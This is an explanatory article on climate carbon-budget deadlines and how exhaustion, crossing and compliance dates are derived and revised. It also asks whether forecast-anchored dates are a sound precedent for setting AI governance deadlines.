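# Climate carbon-budget deadlines as a precedent for AI governance dates based on forecasts

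## Dated targets in climate policy and in AI governance

A dated target is a promise, a law or a demand that ties an action to a calendar year. Climate policy has used such targets since the early 1990s. Many now start from a limit on global warming that governments choose. Scientists estimate how much carbon dioxide the world can still emit within that limit, and someone converts that amount into a year. People can similarly demand that rules on artificial intelligence be in place by a certain year because forecasters expect AI systems to reach some capability around then. Many of the climate dates have already passed, so there is a record of what people did about them.

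### The institutions behind the climate dates

The science for climate policy comes through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN's World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and Environment Programme set up in 1988 and which has 195 member governments. According to the IPCC, it does no research itself; volunteer experts assess the thousands of papers published each year, and other experts and governments review what they write. The IPCC (2024) calls its assessments "policy-relevant but not policy prescriptive". A year in an IPCC report is therefore an estimate under stated assumptions, and it becomes an obligation only if someone outside the IPCC makes it one.

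The obligations come from treaties. Governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) in New York in May 1992, and it took effect in March 1994. It has 198 parties, according to the treaty secretariat's explainer, *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, and its ultimate aim is to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate system. The treaty sets no numerical threshold for "dangerous". It requires states to act for human safety even while the science is uncertain, a principle borrowed from the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The parties meet every year at a Conference of the Parties (COP).

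Countries adopted the Paris Agreement at the COP in December 2015, and it took effect in November 2016. The treaty is legally binding, but each country chooses its own emission cuts and submits them in a national plan every five years. Each plan should be more ambitious than the last. UNFCCC's *The Paris Agreement* listed 194 parties as of 27 January 2026. The United States left that day, according to EconoTimes's *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). Earlier that month, the Trump administration had also begun leaving the 1992 UN climate convention and had withdrawn from the IPCC, according to AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026). The exit from the convention is due in 2027.

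The parties took about two decades to agree on a number for "dangerous". *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) lists greenhouse gas concentration, ocean heat content and sea level rise among the candidate measures. Global temperature became the standard measure, and from the mid-1990s the usual threshold was 2°C above pre-industrial levels. The lower figure of 1.5°C came late. In his lecture *Why 1.5° C Matters* (2023), Myles Allen, a climate physicist who helped lead the opening chapter of the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C, recalls that small island states had pushed for the figure while most scientists were paying no attention to the negotiations. Some sceptical governments accepted it only on condition that the UN commission a special report on it. The IPCC had just over two years to write that report, instead of the usual six or seven, and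 at the start of 2016 most of the literature it needed did not exist.

### What the 1.5°C limit measures

The Paris Agreement's goal is to hold the rise in global average temperature "well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Both limits refer to a long-term average, so a single year above either one does not breach it.

The distinction mattered in 2024, which was probably the first calendar year to average more than 1.5°C above the 1850–1900 level. WMO (2025) put the year's average at 1.55°C, give or take 0.13°C, but its experts put long-term warming at only about 1.3°C. Part of the difference came from El Niño, a natural and temporary warming of the tropical Pacific that raises temperatures worldwide, which lasted from mid-2023 to May 2024. WMO stressed that the world had not yet missed the Paris goal, but acknowledged that the treaty does not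 specifically define the period over which to measure warming. A later review under the UN climate convention partly resolved this. According to the paper *A year above 1.5 °C signals that Earth is most probably within the 20-year period*, the review clarified that governments assess the goal over decades and that it covers only human-caused warming.

By November 2026, a second year above 1.5°C was close to certain. WAM's *Copernicus predicts 2026 to be second-warmest year on record* (2026) reports that the EU's Copernicus climate service expected 2026 to average above 1.5°C, with October alone at 1.75°C, and that the service repeated that this would not be a formal breach. WMO's *State of the climate in 2026 gives new meaning to phrase "off the charts"* (2026) puts the average for January to September at about 1.47°C.

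Allen's lecture explains why it is hard to measure a long-term average for the present. Meteorologists traditionally average over 30 years. If the world warms by 0.2°C a decade, the average of the past 30 years describes the climate of 15 years ago and is 0.3°C too low. The 2018 report instead used a 30-year window centred on the current year. Half of the window is observed, and the other half assumes that the recent trend continues, with the effect of volcanoes and similar outside shocks removed. The next full IPCC assessment, in 2021, switched to the average of the latest ten years. The 1.1°C in that year's headlines was the average for 2010–2019, about 0.1°C below what the earlier definition would have given for 2021.

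The pre-industrial baseline has also been revised. In Paris, negotiators heard that the world had already warmed by 0.85°C. Researchers have since recovered more nineteenth-century data and concluded that 1850–1900 was about 0.1°C cooler than they had thought, which puts warming just before Paris at around 1°C. The revision doesn't change any present-day temperature reading, but at a warming rate of 0.2°C a decade, it means the world reaches 1.5°C five years earlier.

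The year matters to more than specialists because, Allen reports, many countries regard the date of a "breach" as the trigger for "loss and damage" payments, money for countries that climate change has harmed. Others strongly disagree. Allen himself sees 1.5°C as a milestone that has always worked like a New Year's resolution. A smoker has no more medical reason to stop on 1 January than on any other day, but people respond to such dates, and someone who fails on the first can still stop on the third.

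### Forecasts, backcasts and three kinds of date

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, and when, given present trends and stated assumptions. A backcast is a plan made by choosing a desired end state and working back to the steps and dates it requires. Suppose a household has 600 litres of heating oil and burns 20 litres a day. The forecast is that the tank will be empty in 30 days. If the next delivery is 60 days away and the family wants heat until then, the backcast is that it must burn no more than 10 litres a day, starting today.

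A mild month would prove the forecast wrong but not the backcast, which is a plan the family either follows or does not. If the family keeps burning 20 litres a day for ten days, it has 400 litres left for the remaining 50 days, and the plan tightens to 8 litres a day. The oil does not run out on the day the family misses its first target, but the family loses some of the easier ways to make it last until the end.

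Climate policy uses both forecasts and backcasts. For the forecast, *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026) estimates that human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025 and is rising by 0.27°C a decade. At that rate, the remaining 0.13°C before 1.5°C would take a little under five years from 2025, until about 2030. This fits the summary on the website of the journal *Earth System Science Data* (2026), which in June 2026 put the passing of 1.5°C about four years away. The UNFCCC's explainer on the Paris Agreement gives a backcast, which works backward from a goal. To limit warming to 1.5°C, it states, emissions must peak before 2025 and fall 43% by 2030. The secretariat still displayed that sentence in 2026, after the first deadline had passed, and in January of that year AP described global emissions as still rising annually.

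Three kinds of date come out of this work, and it helps to keep them apart.

An exhaustion date is the date on which a remaining carbon budget runs out at a stated rate of emissions. The budget is the net amount of carbon dioxide that the world can still emit while keeping warming below a stated limit with a stated probability. For 1.5°C it stood at 130 billion tonnes at the start of 2026, enough for around three years at current emissions, according to research reported in EU Reporter's *Climate change*. That puts the exhaustion date at about the beginning of 2029, but only if emissions continue at the same rate. According to Asayama and colleagues, cutting emissions slows the countdown, reaching net zero (when removals from the air balance whatever emissions remain) would stop it, and removing more than the world emits would reverse it.

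A crossing date is the date on which forecasters expect a measured quantity to pass a threshold, such as the 2030 estimate for 1.5°C of warming. The same researchers also give an exhaustion date, which differs by about a year because they calculate it from the remaining carbon budget rather than from the temperature trend.

A compliance date is the date by which a law, treaty or pledge requires something. For example, the 1992 convention expected industrialised countries to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, and the Biden administration promised to cut US emissions by 61% to 66% by 2035. People can move or abolish a compliance date by decision, as the American withdrawals show. Leaving a treaty does not postpone the other two kinds of date, and it brings them closer if emissions are higher as a result.

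Speakers easily switch between these dates. A minister might tell an audience that, according to scientists, the carbon budget will run out in three years (an exhaustion date), that warming will then pass 1.5°C (a crossing date) and that parliament must therefore legislate within three years (a compliance date). Each claim may be defensible, but the inference to the legislative deadline is weak, because the number of years until a budget runs out does not determine how long a parliament should take, and a law passed a year later still cuts emissions.

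In 2017, *Nature* published "Three years to safeguard our climate", an essay by seven prominent figures in climate policy. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) revisited it in the week its deadline fell due. The essay said that 2020 mattered for a reason that had "more to do with physics than politics": if emissions rose or even stayed level beyond that year, the Paris goals would become "almost unattainable". But 2020 was a backcast milestone, a date worked out backward from the Paris goals. Working it out requires an assumption about how fast economies can cut emissions once they begin, which is a matter of engineering and politics at least as much as physics. A reader who took the essay's claim about physics literally would have expected something to happen in the atmosphere in 2020.

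Asayama and colleagues criticize deadlines, but they too blur the distinction between kinds of date. They trace the "12 years" of the 2018 headlines to an estimate of when warming would reach 1.5°C, which is a crossing date. A few lines later, they define the climate deadline as the "due date" for exhausting the carbon budget.

### Dates for AI rules

A forecast-anchored date is a compliance date for AI governance chosen because a capability is forecast to arrive at about that time. Suppose a legislator proposes that a licensing law for the most capable AI systems take effect by the end of 2027, because forecasters expect such systems to carry out month-long software projects unaided in 2028. If the forecast then slips to 2031, or the capability arrives early, the date in the bill stays the same even though the reason for it has changed. The climate milestones for 2025 and 2030 were worked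 back from a temperature limit that governments had agreed on, whereas the legislator has no agreed limit to work back from.

One reason to fix a date rather than wait for evidence of a capability is that institutions are slow. Jared Perlo, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, made this argument in *After Paris* (2025), following the international AI summit in Paris that February. He points out that governments needed 21 years of COPs to reach the Paris Agreement, and he thinks AI will develop faster than international governance usually moves. He wants governments to begin talks on binding agreements at the next summit and to have draft text ready for when severe risks become concrete. He names no year and does not use a capability forecast, so his argument supports an early start more than a particular deadline. But anyone who accepts it and has a forecast they trust can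 count back from the expected date of the capability to the latest safe time to begin.

Perlo also argues that AI policymakers could act under uncertainty, as the climate convention did when the first COPs met years before the scientific consensus on human responsibility for warming had become really strong. He acknowledges that views on AI are unsettled. The first International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts, records that some people expect severe risks within a few years and others think them decades away. This disagreement is a reason both to prepare before the evidence is in and to doubt any single predicted year. An error in Perlo's article is also a small warning about borrowing climate dates. He writes that the previous twelve months had exceeded the warming limit set in Paris, but that limit refers to the long-term average, not a single hot year.

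The other reason to set a date is that it conveys urgency. Asayama and colleagues grant that degrees and billions of tonnes convey little urgency to non-experts, whereas everyone understands running out of time. They also cite psychological research in which people short of time concentrate on the task at hand. But they argue that the harms of a deadline outweigh these benefits. People who concentrate on one task neglect whatever looks less pressing, such as whether a policy is fair. People under a tight deadline also tend to borrow time, so politicians may look for ways to extend the date, for instance by letting temperature exceed the limit for a while and counting its later return as success. And if the date passes without visible catastrophe, the public may conclude that scientists raised a false alarm.

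They published this in 2019, before the dates that worried them, so it amounts to a set of predictions. Allen's New Year's resolution implies a milder prediction, that people who miss a date can pick another and carry on. To compare both with events since then, we can look at whether governments and companies sped up as their dates approached, or moved the dates, redefined the targets, or let them lapse. We can also look at whether the public lost trust after a deadline passed. The answers may not tell us anything about AI, because a date based on tonnes of carbon dioxide may have little in common with one based on a capability forecast.

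## How a temperature limit becomes a carbon budget and then a date

On current estimates, the carbon budget for 1.5°C will run out in early 2029, and warming will reach 1.5°C in about 2030. Both dates come from the same paper, and a reader can reproduce them with a few lines of arithmetic because the climate responds to carbon dioxide in an unusually simple way.

### Why the total matters

Many pollutants leave the air within days or weeks, but carbon dioxide builds up, and part of what people emit this year will still be there centuries from now. Global temperature therefore follows total emissions to date more closely than emissions in any one year. Several research groups found this at about the same time, including Allen, Frame and colleagues in *Warming caused by cumulative carbon emissions towards the trillionth tonne* (2009) and Matthews, Gillett and colleagues in *The proportionality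 of global warming to cumulative carbon emissions* (2009). The IPCC adopted the finding in 2013 and reaffirmed it in 2021. Piers Forster of the University of Leeds and his co-authors, whose annual update in Earth System Science Data follows the IPCC's methods, describe the link as close to linearly proportional, meaning that twice the total emissions cause roughly twice the warming from CO2.

The slope of that line is the transient climate response to cumulative emissions (TCRE), which is the warming caused by each 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2. The IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was 0.45°C, with a likely range from 0.27°C to 0.63°C. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports a UN Environment Programme calculation that five years of emissions at today's level, about 200 billion tonnes, add around 0.1°C to peak warming. Multiplying 200 billion tonnes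 by the IPCC's best estimate of the TCRE gives 0.09°C.

Warming rises in a roughly straight line with total CO2 emissions, over the range that matters for policy, because several effects roughly cancel. Each extra tonne of CO2 in the air traps slightly less additional heat than the one before, because the gas already absorbs most of the radiation at the wavelengths it absorbs best. But oceans and forests take up a smaller share of each extra tonne as total emissions grow, so more of it stays in the air. The deep ocean also draws less heat away from the surface as it warms.

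Because warming from CO2 rises roughly in a straight line with total emissions, their timing hardly matters for the final temperature. Emitting 400 billion tonnes over ten years leads to about the same warming as emitting them over forty. CO2 also keeps adding warming until net emissions reach zero. So a government that accepts a temperature limit in effect accepts a limit on total CO2 emissions, and subtracting past emissions from that limit gives the remaining budget.

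### The five inputs

The slope alone does not give a budget, because other substances also change the temperature and most of the 1.5°C of warming has already happened. Forster and colleagues combine five estimates, using the method of the IPCC's 2021 report, *Climate Change 2021: The Physical Science Basis*.

The most important input is warming so far. This includes only the warming that people have caused, averaged over the latest ten years, which gives 1.24°C for 2016–2025. The TCRE then converts the warming left before the limit into tonnes of CO2.

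Committed warming, technically called the "zero emissions commitment", is the further warming that past CO2 emissions would cause if emissions stopped. The surface would keep warming for a while as the ocean caught up, but land and sea would also keep absorbing CO2 from the air, which has a cooling effect. The IPCC's central estimate is that the two effects cancel out, though the net result could be some warming or some cooling. The published calculation for 2026 therefore has no term for committed warming.

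Warming from everything other than CO2 also takes up part of the allowance. Methane and nitrous oxide warm the planet, while sulphur dioxide from coal and ship fuel cools it by forming fine particles that reflect sunlight. Cutting sulphur emissions therefore removes some of that cooling. Forster and colleagues allow 0.10°C for the combined future effect of these non-CO2 factors in a world on its way to net zero.

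The last input covers feedbacks in the Earth system that the other four miss, such as carbon escaping from thawing permafrost. It comes off the budget directly in tonnes. Put together:

remaining budget = (limit − warming so far − committed warming − future non-CO2 warming) ÷ TCRE − feedbacks − CO2 emitted since the middle of the ten-year period

The final subtraction is needed because the 1.24°C figure is a ten-year average, which represents warming at the middle of the decade, the end of 2020. The world has emitted five more years of CO2 since then.

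### The calculation for 2026

With the published inputs, the degrees come first:

(1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10) ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 360 billion tonnes from the start of 2021

People emitted 213 billion tonnes between then and the end of 2025, and the feedbacks reduce the budget by another 7 billion. Subtracting 220 from 360 gives 140, or 136 with the unrounded quotient. The published budget is 130 billion tonnes. Rounding in the inputs is enough to explain the gap, since changing the figure for warming so far by 0.005°C changes the result by 11 billion tonnes.

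Each hundredth of a degree of warming changes the carbon budget by about 22 billion tonnes of CO2, or half a year of emissions. Researchers corrected the nineteenth-century baseline by a tenth of a degree, which is equivalent to about 220 billion tonnes, more than the whole remaining budget.

Global CO2 emissions in 2025 were about 42 billion tonnes by the measure that Forster and colleagues use. At that rate, the remaining budget of 130 billion tonnes would last 3.1 years and run out early in 2029. This calculation assumes that emissions stay level and then stop overnight, which nobody expects. If emissions instead fell in a straight line from 42 billion tonnes to zero, the budget would last twice as long, and the world would have to reach net zero early in 2032.

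### Why the temperature arrives later than the budget runs out

The crossing date of about 2030 can be calculated without a carbon budget, from the level of human-caused warming in 2025 (1.37°C) and its rate of increase (0.27°C a decade). Forster and colleagues give the rate a likely range of 0.2°C to 0.4°C a decade, which alone puts the crossing anywhere from late 2028 to the end of 2031. The range for the 2025 level is wider, from 1.1°C to 1.7°C, so the world may already have passed 1.5°C or may be as much as 15 years away from it at the present rate.

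The budget runs out a year or more before warming reaches the limit, and the gap can be roughly explained from the inputs. At 42 billion tonnes a year, CO2 adds about 0.19°C a decade. The other 0.08°C of the current trend comes from everything else, including the loss of sulphur's cooling effect. If the trend continues, warming will have reached about 1.46°C when the budget runs out in early 2029. By then, only about two-thirds of the 0.10°C set aside for non-CO2 warming will have happened. Even if CO2 emissions stopped at that point, the rest would still come and would bring warming to the limit.

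An exhaustion date is the last moment at which stopping CO2 emissions instantly would still leave the stated chance of staying below 1.5°C. Forster and colleagues warn that it should not exactly match the date when warming crosses 1.5°C, because of committed warming and the changing effect of other gases and particles.

News reports often treat the date the budget runs out as the date warming passes the limit. A BusinessGreen headline about an earlier edition of the *Global Carbon Budget*, an annual count of emissions, reported a 50% chance of warming "consistently" exceeding 1.5°C in about six years. Even an error of a year or so matters, because the two dates respond differently to policy and to new data. A sudden fall in CO2 emissions would immediately make the budget last longer, while a new temperature record can move the date it runs out even if emissions stay the same.

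### How the odds change the date

A budget of 130 billion tonnes gives a 50% chance of staying within the temperature limit. The chance reflects uncertainty about the TCRE. If the true value is high, each tonne causes more warming and the budget is smaller, so a government that wants better odds has to plan for a high value. Replacing 0.45°C with 0.63°C, the top of the IPCC's likely range, reduces the quotient from about 360 billion tonnes to about 250 billion. The same subtractions then leave about 30 billion tonnes, the budget that Forster and colleagues publish for an 83% chance.

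Their full set of budgets for 1.5°C ranges from 10 billion to 480 billion tonnes. The dates in the right-hand column come from dividing each budget by 42 billion tonnes a year.

| Chance of staying below 1.5°C | Budget from the start of 2026 (billion tonnes of CO2) | Exhaustion date |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 480 | mid-2037 |
| 17% | 340 | early 2034 |
| 33% | 210 | start of 2031 |
| 50% | 130 | early 2029 |
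| 67% | 80 | late 2027 |
| 83% | 30 | September 2026 |
| 90% | 10 | March 2026 |

A single paper thus supports exhaustion dates eleven years apart for the same temperature limit. Scientists can estimate the odds of staying within the limit for each budget, but how much risk of failure to accept is a political choice. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) projected that the budget for an 83% chance of success would run out during 2026. The date also depends on the limit chosen. For 2°C, the budget for a 50% chance is 1,050 billion tonnes, enough for 25 years.

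News reports tend to blur or omit the probability attached to a carbon budget. Asianet Newsable's *Only 3 years left to limit global warming to 1.5°C* says 130 billion tonnes remain for "a good chance" of staying below the limit, although the chance is 50%. The same article gives recent emissions as 53 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, which is about the total for all greenhouse gases in CO2 equivalents. Dividing the CO2 budget by that figure would bring the exhaustion date forward by more than seven months. The Straits Times' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026) omits the probability and defines the budget as what people can emit before warming exceeds 1.5°C.

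The full table understates the uncertainty because its percentages cover only the TCRE. Future emissions of other gases could raise or lower each budget by about 200 billion tonnes. The central figures assume that the world cuts methane emissions by about half, nitrous oxide by about a fifth and sulphur dioxide by about four-fifths between 2020 and 2050. If the world cuts the warming gases much more than that, the even-chance budget could approach 330 billion tonnes and last until late 2033. If it cuts them much less, the budget could be as low as minus 70 billion tonnes, meaning it ran out in 2024.

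A negative budget means that past emissions already commit the world to passing the limit, and that only removing more CO2 than people emit could bring the temperature back down. When Forster and colleagues include the uncertainty about committed warming, other gases and poorly represented feedbacks, the budgets for a high chance of staying within low temperature limits turn negative. A minister who announces "three years left" is therefore, probably unknowingly, assuming a particular chance of staying within the limit and a particular path for methane emissions.

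### The budget that grew

The first widely used carbon budgets for 1.5°C were much smaller than later ones. In *Climate Change 2014: Synthesis Report*, the IPCC gave 400 billion tonnes of CO₂ from the start of 2011 for a 66% chance of staying below the limit, and 550 billion for a 50% chance. At roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, the 400 billion would last until about the end of 2020. About half of it had been emitted by the time negotiators met in Paris in December 2015 and wrote 1.5°C into the treaty.

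Richard Millar and nine co-authors, including Allen, Forster and Pierre Friedlingstein, revisited the number in *Emission budgets and pathways consistent with limiting warming to 1.5 °C* (2017). The earlier figure came from climate model simulations that start in the nineteenth century. Researchers took the total CO2 emitted in each simulation by the time it passed 1.5°C, then subtracted actual emissions to date. But when simulated emissions matched the actual total, the models were on average about 0.3°C warmer than observations. The resulting budget therefore allowed for about 0.3°C less future warming than the observations did.

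Millar's group worked out the remaining budget from present-day warming, rather than by subtracting an estimate of past emissions from a total budget. They put human-caused warming at about 0.9°C, which left 0.6°C before the 1.5°C limit, and looked at how much more CO2 it took to warm the models by another 0.6°C. For two-thirds of the models to stay within that, emissions after 2015 had to remain below about 200 billion tonnes of carbon, or some 730 billion tonnes of CO2 (a tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of CO2).

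The exhaustion date for a two-in-three chance moved from about 2020 to about 2033. *The Times* of London reported the paper under a headline that began "We were wrong", and Michael Grubb, a co-author, told the newspaper that he had become more hopeful about the target. Other outlets presented the paper as an admission that climate models had exaggerated global warming and that the problem was less urgent than people had thought. Allen and Millar replied in *The Guardian* within days that both claims were false. Their paper concluded that 1.5°C was "not yet a geophysical impossibility", but that meeting it would probably still require deeper and faster emissions cuts than countries had promised.

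Part of the confusion arose because a small correction to the science moved the deadline a long way. A mismatch of 0.3°C made little difference to model projections of 3°C or more of warming over a century of high emissions, but it was half of the 0.6°C that remained before 1.5°C. Reporters who saw the deadline move that far assumed that the science had changed just as much.

Other climate scientists objected more narrowly that the estimate of 0.9°C relied on a temperature record with few stations in the Arctic, where warming is fastest. A record that covered the Arctic more fully showed more warming so far, which left less than 0.6°C before the limit and therefore a smaller budget. This criticism undermined the specific figures but not the approach of counting from the present.

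The IPCC adopted the approach in *Global Warming of 1.5°C* (2018), the report behind the "twelve years" headlines. Counting from the start of 2018, it gave a budget of 580 billion tonnes of CO2 for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C and 420 billion for a 66% chance, roughly 300 billion more than the 2014 method would have left. It also gave larger budgets of 770 and 570 billion tonnes. The smaller pair measures warming over the ocean by the temperature of the air just above it, while the larger pair uses the temperature of the water, as most historical records do. The water has warmed slightly less than the air. At even odds, the two budgets differ by 190 billion tonnes, or more than four years of emissions. Almost all public discussion used the smaller pair.

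### From 500 billion tonnes to 130

The 2021 IPCC report put the remaining budget for an even chance at 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020. That was almost exactly the 2018 estimate minus the roughly 80 billion tonnes emitted in the two years since that estimate's starting point. For a 67% chance, the 2021 budget was 400 billion tonnes, somewhat more than the 2018 figure minus those emissions, because scientists had narrowed the range for the TCRE and a cautious planner no longer had to allow for such a high value.

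A larger change came two years later, when *Assessing the size and uncertainty of remaining carbon budgets* (Lamboll et al., 2023) put the even-chance budget at about 250 billion tonnes from January 2023. Three years of emissions alone would have lowered the IPCC's figure to roughly 375 billion. Most of the further drop came from updated models of how particles and gases other than CO2 affect the temperature. These models showed that sulphur pollution had been hiding more warming than the IPCC had allowed for. Lamboll and colleagues also pointed out that the 1.5°C budgets had become so small that minor changes in the calculation now alter them by a large percentage.

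Forster's group has published an update every year since 2023 to cover the long gaps between IPCC reports. According to the latest edition, the budget has fallen by about 370 billion tonnes since the 2021 report, from 500 to 130. Emissions between 2020 and 2025 used up about 250 billion tonnes. The new treatment of sulphur and the other non-CO2 effects lowered the estimate by around 100 billion, a newer set of emission scenarios by about 10 billion, and higher-than-expected warming in recent years by a few tens of billions. These figures are rounded and do not add up exactly.

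So about two-thirds of the fall in the budget is carbon that people emitted, and one-third is re-estimation. If scientists had learned nothing new after 2021, the budget at the start of 2026 would have been 250 billion tonnes and would have run out at the end of 2031. Re-estimation brought that date forward by nearly three years, which no government could have prevented by cutting emissions faster.

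The Global Carbon Budget, the emissions count behind BusinessGreen's headline, publishes its own estimate of the remaining carbon budget every November. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) put the budget for an even chance of staying within the temperature limit at 170 billion tonnes, according to Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026). The November 2026 edition put it at 150 billion tonnes, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026).

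The table below lists the estimates for 1.5°C. To make them comparable, the last column uses an emissions rate of 42 billion tonnes a year for every row, although emissions were slightly lower in the early 2010s.

| Estimate | Counted from the start of | Chance | Billion tonnes of CO2 | Exhaustion date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2014 | 2011 | 50% | 550 | early 2024 |
| IPCC, 2014 | 2011 | 66% | 400 | mid-2020 |
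| Millar and colleagues, 2017 | 2016 | 66% of models | about 730 | mid-2033 |
| IPCC, 2018 | 2018 | 50% | 580 | late 2031 |
| IPCC, 2018 | 2018 | 66% | 420 | start of 2028 |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2020 | 50% | 500 | late 2031 |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2020 | 67% | 400 | mid-2029 |
| Lamboll and colleagues, 2023 | 2023 | 50% | 250 | late 2028 |
| Annual update, 2023 | 2023 | 50% | 250 | late 2028 |
| Annual update, 2024 | 2024 | 50% | 200 | late 2028 |
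| Annual update, 2025 | 2025 | 50% | 130 | early 2028 |
| Annual update, 2026 | 2026 | 50% | 130 | early 2029 |
| Global Carbon Budget, 2025 | 2026 | 50% | 170 | early 2030 |
| Global Carbon Budget, 2026 | 2027 | 50% | 150 | mid-2030 |

From 2018 on, every even-chance estimate in the table puts the exhaustion date between early 2028 and late 2031. The table leaves out the IPCC's larger 2018 figure of 770 billion tonnes, which would have lasted until 2036. Apart from that figure, the dates have been steadier than the press coverage suggests. They have also been steadier than the tonnages, which fell by more than three-quarters over the same period, mostly because people kept emitting. The largest shift came from the change of method between 2014 and 2018. A law tied to the exhaustion date estimated in 2014 would have come due before the IPCC published its next full assessment, and by then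 the IPCC had already abandoned the number behind that date.

### Two years running with three years left

In June 2025 the annual update put the budget at 130 billion tonnes from the start of that year. A Phys.org article, *Global carbon emissions on track to exhaust 1.5°C budget in three years*, reported that this left a little over three years. The June 2026 update also gave 130 billion tonnes, counted from the start of 2026, and the time left was again a little over three years, although the world had emitted about 42 billion tonnes in between.

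Climate Change Tracker explains that estimated human-caused warming had risen by less than expected, which largely offset the year's emissions. According to Forster and colleagues, the rise was small partly because a new version of a standard temperature dataset slightly lowered the estimate of historical warming. At the current TCRE, 42 billion tonnes corresponds to 0.02°C. The revision that delayed the deadline by a year was therefore far smaller than the uncertainty range around the decade's warming, which is 0.5°C wide.

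The previous year's revision had lowered the budget, which fell by 70 billion tonnes between the 2024 and 2025 updates, well over a year's emissions. From the 2023 update to the 2026 update, it fell by 120 billion tonnes, while people emitted about 125 billion. The yearly revisions nearly cancelled out, so the trend across several editions is much more informative than the change from one edition to the next. But a newspaper that reported each edition by itself would have told its readers that the time left shrank by almost two years and then did not shrink at all.

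The crossing date barely moved in the meantime. Climate Change Tracker's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024* put 1.5°C around five years away, and its successor, *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025*, put it around four years away, so both point to about 2030. The budget is more sensitive because it is the small amount left after large subtractions. In the latest calculation, 360 minus 220 leaves 140, so a 10% error in the 360 would change the budget by more than 25%.

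The wording used to describe a budget can also make it harder to interpret. In November 2025 the Global Carbon Budget team called the 1.5°C budget "virtually exhausted", though it estimated that 170 billion tonnes remained, or four years of emissions, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions to set new record in 2025* (2025). A year later the team reported 150 billion tonnes. Subtracting the 43.3 billion tonnes of emissions it projects for 2026 would have left about 127 billion, so re-estimation again offset part of the year's emissions.

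Even estimates of past emissions change. Carbon Brief reports that the 2026 edition raised its estimates of historical fossil emissions by around 0.3 billion tonnes a year, largely because it lowered its estimate of how much CO2 ageing cement absorbs. It projects that in 2026 fossil emissions will fall by 0.4% but total emissions will rise to a record, with the whole increase coming from land use, the hardest part to measure.

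Three budgets are therefore available for the start of 2027, all for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. The IPCC's 2021 figure, minus emissions since then, leaves about 207 billion tonnes, which would run out in late 2031 at current emission rates. The Global Carbon Budget uses its own method and gives 150 billion, which would last until mid-2030 at the same rates. The annual update by Forster and colleagues, minus 2026 emissions, leaves about 87 billion, which would last until the start of 2029. The teams overlap. Friedlingstein and Zeke Hausfather, who presented the figure of 150 billion, also helped write the update that implies 87 billion. The gap between the highest and lowest figures corresponds to about 0.05°C of warming.

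The IPCC's figure is the oldest of the three and the only one that governments have formally accepted. Its replacement has no date yet. In October 2026 governments failed to agree on a timeline for the next round of IPCC reports and scheduled further talks for 1–3 December, according to Carbon Brief's *Cited 10 November* (2026).

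## How the 2018 report came to mean twelve years

The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C sets no twelve-year deadline, but on the day of its release newspapers reported that the world had twelve years left. By the following summer, an American presidential candidate was counting down the years. The number comes from subtracting 2018 from 2030. The report's summary for policymakers mentions 2030 in two statements about timing, which mean different things.

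### Two statements about 2030

The summary of *Global Warming of 1.5°C*, the IPCC's 2018 report, forecast that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at its current rate. The IPCC uses "likely" for a chance of at least 66%. By 2017 people had warmed the planet by about 1.0°C, with a likely range of 0.8°C to 1.2°C, and were adding about 0.2°C a decade. At that rate, another half a degree takes 25 years, so the best estimate was around 2040, and 2030 was the early end of the range. The summary also said that past emissions alone were unlikely to bring warming to 1.5°C.

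The other statement is a backcast. In model pathways that stay within 1.5°C, or exceed it by less than 0.1°C, CO2 emissions fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. In the middle half of these pathways, emissions fall by 40% to 60% by 2030 and reach net zero between 2045 and 2055. The IPCC assessed these pathways but did not create them. Its chair, Jim Skea, was still explaining in 2026 that "there are no IPCC Scenarios", according to Island Times' *IPCC chief says 1.5C threshold near as scientists push ahead*. Allen and colleagues wrote in a chart caption that the four illustrative pathways shown "do not indicate requirements". The 2030 cut and the net-zero date also depend on the temperature limit. In most pathways that stay below 2°C, emissions fall by about 25% by 2030 and reach net zero around 2070.

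In the forecast, twelve years is roughly the shortest likely wait before long-term warming reaches 1.5°C, if the current trend continues. In the backcast, it is the time the world has to cut emissions nearly in half, which means starting almost at once. Allen and colleagues wrote that emissions had to start falling "well before 2030" to avoid overshoot and a heavy reliance on removing CO2 later. Neither the forecast nor the backcast implies that a catastrophe begins in 2030. But a person who has only the forecast in mind waits for something to happen that year, when the backcast requires work in 2019.

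### From the summary to the slogan

The headline statements for the IPCC's *Global Warming of 1.5°C* (2018) include the full range of 2030 to 2052, the word "likely" and the condition that warming continues at its current rate, so this short version of the report did not cause the confusion.

The IPCC (2018) was less careful in its press release of 8 October. It left out the 2030–2052 range and wrote that CO2 emissions "would need to fall by about 45 percent" by 2030. The scientists had described what happens in a set of model pathways, and the press office turned this into something the world must do. It also dropped the 40–60% range and the phrase "no or limited overshoot", though it mentioned further down that a temporary overshoot would mean relying more on CO2 removal. A reporter with just the press release could have reached "twelve years" only by counting the years to the 45% milestone.

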